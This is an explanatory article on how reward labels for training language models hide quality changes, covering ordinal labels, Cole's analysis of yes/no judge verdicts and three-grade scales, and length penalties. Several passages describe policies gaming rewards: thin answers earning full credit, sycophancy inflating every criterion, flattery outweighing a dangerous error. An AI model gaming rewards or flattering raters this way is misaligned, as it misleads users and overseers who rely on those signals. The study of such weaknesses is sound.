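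When the new model scored the worse answer higher, the average gap was 0.5 points, against 3.8 for plain Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that its errors were much less severe. The smaller gap may be partly an effect of scale, since their method penalizes large scores. If one model's scores are all several times larger than another's, its errors are larger too, even if they are no larger relative to its score gaps when it ranks answers correctly. GRPO's division by the spread would also remove a difference in scale.

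The method worked well even with miscalibrated labels. The average RewardBench score was 84.3% with the original labels and stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% when the team moved labels by one level, even when they moved every label. The model could compensate by adjusting the borders between its levels. It could not correct for flattery this way, because the shift from flattery depends on the answer.

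### Changes that leave every verdict the same

Comparisons hide the size of a difference, while yes/no labels hide how far an answer is from the pass mark. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, studies judge models that privately score an answer but report only whether it passes. If the pass mark is $\tau$, the score $s$ can change to

$$s' = \tau + d\,(s - \tau), \qquad d > 0$$

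without changing any verdict. A value of $d$ above 1 moves every score away from the pass mark, and a value below 1 moves every score towards it. No score crosses it. The table shows four answers with a pass mark of 6 and $d = 0.5$. In the three-grade version, an answer below 4 doesn't meet the criterion and one between 4 and 6 partly meets it.

| Score before | Score after | Yes/no verdict, before and after | Grade before | Grade after |
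|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | No | Not met | Partly met |
| 5 | 5.5 | No | Partly met | Partly met |
| 7 | 6.5 | Yes | Met | Met |
| 9 | 7.5 | Yes | Met | Met |

The best answer has become much worse, but the yes/no labels are the same. The third grade shows a change, but only because the worst answer has improved.

Cole proves that three grades are enough to detect any such stretch if the scores follow a normal distribution. For example, if the border between fail and pass is 6, a pass rate of 84% fits both an average score of 7 with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 2. Adding a border at 4 separates the two cases, because 0.1% of scores fall below it in the first and 2.3% in the second. Two borders determine both the average and the spread, so a fourth grade can't reveal a stretch that three grades miss.

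This proof assumes that the top and bottom of the distribution move together. If a policy's excellent answers became mediocre but still passed, and its failing answers stayed the same, a middle grade below the pass mark would not reflect the change. Cole's experiments used such a grade, "partly met", which counted as a failure along with "not met". A judge needs a grade above the pass mark to record a decline among passing answers.

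In the experiments, a judge model graded answers to math and science questions on seven criteria. Cole fitted a distribution to the grades and stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. The yes/no verdicts stayed the same in all 14 cases, as the theorem requires. With three grades instead of two, a statistical test given both distributions could detect each stretch at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 answers. Stretching the judge's actual scores gave a similar result. The effect would thus be large enough to detect, but Cole created the changes artificially.

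If a trick raises every criterion's score in the same pattern as a real improvement would, no function of the scores can distinguish the two, however fine the ratings are. Cole's example is sycophancy that makes an answer look more competent on every criterion. In a constructed case, two policies had identical three-grade results on all seven criteria, but their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points.

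### Why training might drift

A yes/no reward neither encourages nor discourages changes that leave the verdict the same, so a small additional pressure can decide whether training favors them. Suppose a passing answer earns 1 point and engineers subtract 0.01 points for every 100 words. A thorough 600-word answer that deserves 9 out of 10 earns 0.94, while a thin 200-word answer that deserves 7 earns 0.98, so training favors the thin one. If the reward were the score divided by 10, with the same length penalty, the thorough answer would earn 0.84 and the thin one 0.68.

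Similarly, the policy that Chen and colleagues trained for factual accuracy sometimes earned its yes/no reward with very short, uninformative answers. Cole's training runs don't show this kind of drift. Policies that earned reward for presentation and lost it for soundness detectably changed the pattern of verdicts. Four searches through collections of answers also found no natural example of a harmful change that the verdicts would miss completely.

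With human raters, a change is less likely to go completely unnoticed, because averaging their noisy verdicts reveals small differences. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the pass mark is 6, an answer that deserves a 9 passes about 99.9% of the time, and one that deserves a 7.5 passes 93.3% of the time. But the average pass rate of the four answers in the table would be 50% both before and after the change, so an engineer who watched only the overall approval rate would miss it.

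Engineers can use different scales for monitoring and for the reward. They could train on yes/no verdicts and also record a finer grade, which would reveal some declines without giving the policy a direct incentive to raise that grade. Cole instead recommends using the three grades in the reward, along with outside evidence such as known correct answers.

### False gains and missed losses

Training responds differently to the two kinds of weakness. When a trick raises the label without improving the response, each success makes the trick more common, so a small bias can grow into a habit. When the label fails to fall with quality, the policy gains nothing from getting worse, so any decline must have another cause. That decline can be harder to notice, however, because it doesn't lower the reward. The rubric-trained medical policies had both problems, since their scores rose as they added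 material and few criteria checked for false claims.

The two weaknesses can also reinforce each other. Suppose a new version of a policy flatters the user on ten prompts, and on one of them it also introduces a dangerous error. If it wins nine comparisons because of the flattery and loses the tenth because of the error, it wins 90% of the time. A finer label, such as a dollar amount, would keep these small, undeserved wins from outweighing the serious loss. Raters might value the flattery at $0.50 on each prompt and the error at -$50, so the new version would be $45 worse overall.

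Extra levels help a rater report how serious an error is, but they don't help the rater notice it. If the new version states the error so confidently that the rater believes it, the rater may also name $0.50 for the tenth answer, and the total becomes a gain of $5.
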